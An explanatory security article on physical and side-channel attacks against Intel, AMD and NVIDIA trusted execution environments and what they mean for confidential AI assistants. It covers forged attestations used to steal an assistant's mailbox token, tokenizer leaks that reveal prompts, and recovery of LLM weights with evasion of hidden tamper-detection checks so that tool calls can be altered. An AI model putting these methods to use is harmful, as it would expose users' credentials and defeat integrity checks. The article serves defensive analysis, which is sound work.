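The attacker needs control of the server's operating system and enough physical access to watch the encrypted data that passes between its processor and memory. Whoever runs the machine normally has both. The researchers' setup cost less than $1,000.

Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. An observer can tell when a value repeats without decrypting it, and in some cryptographic calculations the repeats reveal the secret key. Intel's older enclaves for PCs varied the encryption with each write. Intel dropped this on servers to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

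On Intel hardware, the team recovered the Provisioning Certification Key of a machine whose attestation status was up to date. SGX and TDX both depend on this key, which is backed by Intel's root certificate and used to certify the keys that sign individual attestations. Someone who holds it can therefore create an attestation key, certify it, and sign an attestation containing any measurement. Because the signature is valid, a verifier can't distinguish this attestation from one that a processor made after measuring real code. The team forged a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at Ritual, a company whose blockchain uses enclaves.

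On AMD's Zen 5 processors, TEE.fail extracted signing keys from an encryption library running inside a confidential virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software, not to AMD's attestation system. AMD added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide memory traffic from someone with physical access.

TEE.fail demonstrates an attack that gets past NVIDIA's protection without breaking into a GPU. The attack combines a forged Intel attestation with a genuine GPU report from a different computer, and passes the checks while the work runs unprotected.

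### Related attacks in 2025 and 2026

| Attack | Protection affected | What the attacker gains | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with older DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations | Needed |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including the ability to alter or replay it | Needed |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with newer DDR5; NVIDIA indirectly | Intel's certification key, and secrets inside AMD virtual machines | Needed |
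| BadFuse (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on its first processor generation, Milan | The root secret behind a chip's attestation keys | Not needed |

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory, while Battering RAM interferes with it. Its hardware costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. The hardware behaves normally while the server checks its memory at startup, then redirects addresses.

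BadFuse is the more worrying successor because an intruder could carry it out remotely. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) assume an attacker who controls the host's software and can replace its firmware. Enclaves should withstand such an attacker. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key, so that a key stolen from an old version can't sign for a newer one. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret s₂₅₅ and computes sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ), where H is a hash function, and version v uses sᵥ. Someone who has sᵥ can compute the values for older versions but not for newer ones, because nobody can reverse H. Someone who has the root secret can compute all of them and forge an attestation for any firmware version.

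AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack starts from a flaw the company had already disclosed. But that flaw is in code that AMD can't change after manufacture, and an attacker who controls the machine can reinstall vulnerable firmware. An update also can't replace a root secret that has already leaked.

### What the manufacturers promise

In its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025), Intel kept its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD ruled out mitigations for the same reason in a notice published the same day, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA also excludes physical attacks, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

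In its response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) wrote that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. For attacks like Battering RAM, it recommends an optional integrity mode on newer processors. In this mode, the processor stores a short check value with each block of memory, which leaves less room for correcting memory errors (Intel, 2026). The check detects changes, so it shouldn't stop an attacker who only reads the memory. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

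Chuang and colleagues accept that the manufacturers never promised complete protection against physical attacks. But they object that many services use enclaves to avoid trusting the operator, who has physical access to the hardware.

### Three kinds of host

The exclusion is reasonable for a large cloud company. The Ritual developer describes armed guards, biometric checks and continuous surveillance at Google's data centres, and argues that a physical attack there would involve several people and probably leave traces. The enclave still protects against an intruder or administrator working remotely, but much less against the company itself, which could open its own servers or receive a secret government order to help.

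The customer also has to know that the machine is in the cloud company's data center. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and the Ritual developer points out that anyone could run it at home and produce a TDX attestation that looks the same as one from Google's cloud. At the time of the essay, Amazon and Microsoft provided signed evidence that a machine was theirs, but Google did so only for a more limited container service.

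A small hosting firm may have one technician with keys to every rack, and its customers have few ways to judge its physical security. Even the much larger OVH and OpenMetal offered TDX servers without signed proof of ownership. Used servers carry a further risk because an attacker could install the WireTap hardware before delivery (The Hacker News, 2025).

The exclusion removes most of the guarantee when the operator is an anonymous person who earns money by running agents at home, because that person has the machine, unlimited time and a financial motive. Some blockchain networks nevertheless admitted any computer with a valid attestation. Adding operators can make such a network's results more reliable, since one honest operator can expose a wrong answer, but it makes shared secrets less safe, since any operator can leak them. Secret Network, for example, gave all its validating machines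 the same master key, and Chuang and colleagues showed that an attack on one machine could recover it.

Secret Labs, which develops that network, acknowledged that an attacker with physical access might forge attestations but said no data or funds were at risk. The company may be confident because the network now requires approval for machines outside Microsoft's cloud. Flashbots, which works on the Ethereum system BuilderNet, said it plans to admit only machines in approved data centres and that the attack compromised no production system. The Ritual developer found that every network that published a response either already had such controls or added them. The exposed projects include ElizaOS, which relied on a verification service that accepted a forged attestation in a test.

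### Leaks through timing and memory access

An operator can also learn an enclave's secrets without opening the server. The enclave shares caches and memory controllers with the host, so the host can measure small delays that depend on what the enclave is doing. The host also manages the enclave's memory pages and can tell which ones the enclave uses, even though it can't read them.

Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used such signals to reconstruct users' prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table. Different words lead to different places in the table, so the pattern of memory accesses reveals the text. The lookup happens on the main processor before the GPU starts, so a confidential GPU doesn't prevent the leak.

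For the dentist assistant, this could expose the email it is reading and any mailbox token pasted into the prompt. A broker can keep the token away from the tokenizer by attaching it outside the model, but the broker's own code could still leak secrets. In a standard test, the researchers recovered the key from an encryption program already known to be vulnerable to cache attacks.

The leak affected all three generations of Intel server processor that Hornetz and colleagues tested, and Intel excludes this type of leak from its threat model too. Software can do more against such leaks than against physical attacks. The researchers built a tokenizer for Llama 3.2 whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. They also suggest that the virtual machine watch for unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses, which could reveal that someone is monitoring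 it.

### Models that are only partly shielded

Some designs protect a model without a confidential GPU. They keep a few secrets in an enclave and send disguised calculations to an ordinary GPU. The enclave adds a random mask m to its data a. The GPU multiplies the sum by the model's weights W and returns W(a + m), and the enclave subtracts Wm to recover Wa.

Calculating Wm for a fresh mask each time is too slow, so designers prepare a few masks in advance and mix them:

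m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + … + αₖmₖ

The enclave can then calculate Wm by mixing the stored results in the same way. But *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that reusing the masks defeats their purpose. Every mask lies in the same k-dimensional space, however randomly the enclave chooses the α values. In the paper's main tests, k was 10, while the data had 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who sees enough results can identify that space and remove the masks' effect.

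Recovering the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B took about 6.2 minutes. The model has eight billion parameters and 32 layers, so recovering the secrets of all the layers one at a time would take a little over three hours. One layer of a 405-billion-parameter model took about 101 minutes. The reconstructed 8B model matched the original's accuracy on a mathematics test. Using more masks slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

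The attack works even if the enclave is perfect, so better enclave hardware wouldn't prevent it. It mainly harms the company that owns the weights, but the same flaw can also endanger an agent's user. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, mix hidden test questions into the GPU's work to catch tampering. Saini and colleagues could tell these tests from real data, so an attacker who controlled the GPU could answer the tests correctly and alter everything else, including the model's choice of tool call. Running the whole model on a confidential GPU avoids giving work to an untrusted one.

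### A forged attestation and the mailbox token

Suppose an attacker has extracted an Intel key and wants the dentist assistant's mailbox token. On an ordinary computer, the attacker creates a key pair and uses the extracted key to sign a statement containing the assistant's published measurement, a recent firmware version, the phone's nonce and the new public key. Every check on the phone succeeds, and the phone encrypts the token so that only the attacker can read it.

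The attacker still has to receive the phone's connection. An anonymous operator hired to run the assistant already receives it. An attacker targeting a customer of a large cloud company would have to redirect the connection, but could use a key stolen from any server the attacker had bought. Attesting after the TLS handshake prevents a relay but not a forgery, because the attacker can put the correct value for the connection into the forged statement.

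As with a token stolen through a relay, the attacker can bypass the assistant's policy engine when using the mailbox, and might be able to reset passwords for other accounts. The attacker could hide the theft by running a copy of the assistant that moves the appointment as requested.

### Proof of ownership

Intel's main response is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Intel's certificate ties each signing key to an identifier for its machine. If an attacker uses a key taken from a server outside an approved cloud company's data centers, the forged attestation still carries that server's identifier, which won't match any of the company's endorsements.

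The Ritual developer wrote that the tools for POE had not shipped, but according to the more recent *TEE Anchor*, Intel's attestation software now includes POE. POE covers only Intel hardware, while TEE Anchor extends the same idea to AMD and Arm. In tests on Intel machines, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to verification. The phone app would need a list of acceptable owners, because an endorsement from the attacker's own company would also have a valid signature.

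These endorsements establish who owns a machine, and the user has to trust the owner to keep it somewhere secure. Proof of Cloud, a registry run by several organisations, instead sends people to check where each processor is. This gives more direct evidence, but the Ritual developer doubts it can work for large numbers of machines. Flashbots' *Mind The Gap* describes a third design that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data centre's operator.

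None of these measures would reliably stop BadFuse, because an intruder could carry it out remotely on a server in an approved data centre. A cautious verifier could refuse attestations from the affected processor generation.

### Revocation and short-lived credentials

A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key, but only after someone discovers the theft. TEE.fail took its key from a machine that still had full trusted status. TEE Anchor lets the machine's owner withdraw approval without waiting for the manufacturer. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) report in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that POE has no built-in way to withdraw an endorsement before it expires, and that Intel's tool sets a default lifetime of five years. They recommend much shorter periods. An owner can also reset an Intel machine to give it a new identifier, which makes its old endorsements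 useless.

Short-lived credentials help less here than against a one-time theft of a token, because an attacker who keeps impersonating the enclave receives a new token whenever the phone renews it. Tying the token to the enclave's key doesn't help, because the key the phone takes to be the enclave's belongs to the attacker.

Narrow permissions still limit the damage. Requiring the user's approval for each sensitive action can also limit it, but only if the mail service or bank checks the approval, because a fake enclave can skip any check that the real one was supposed to make.
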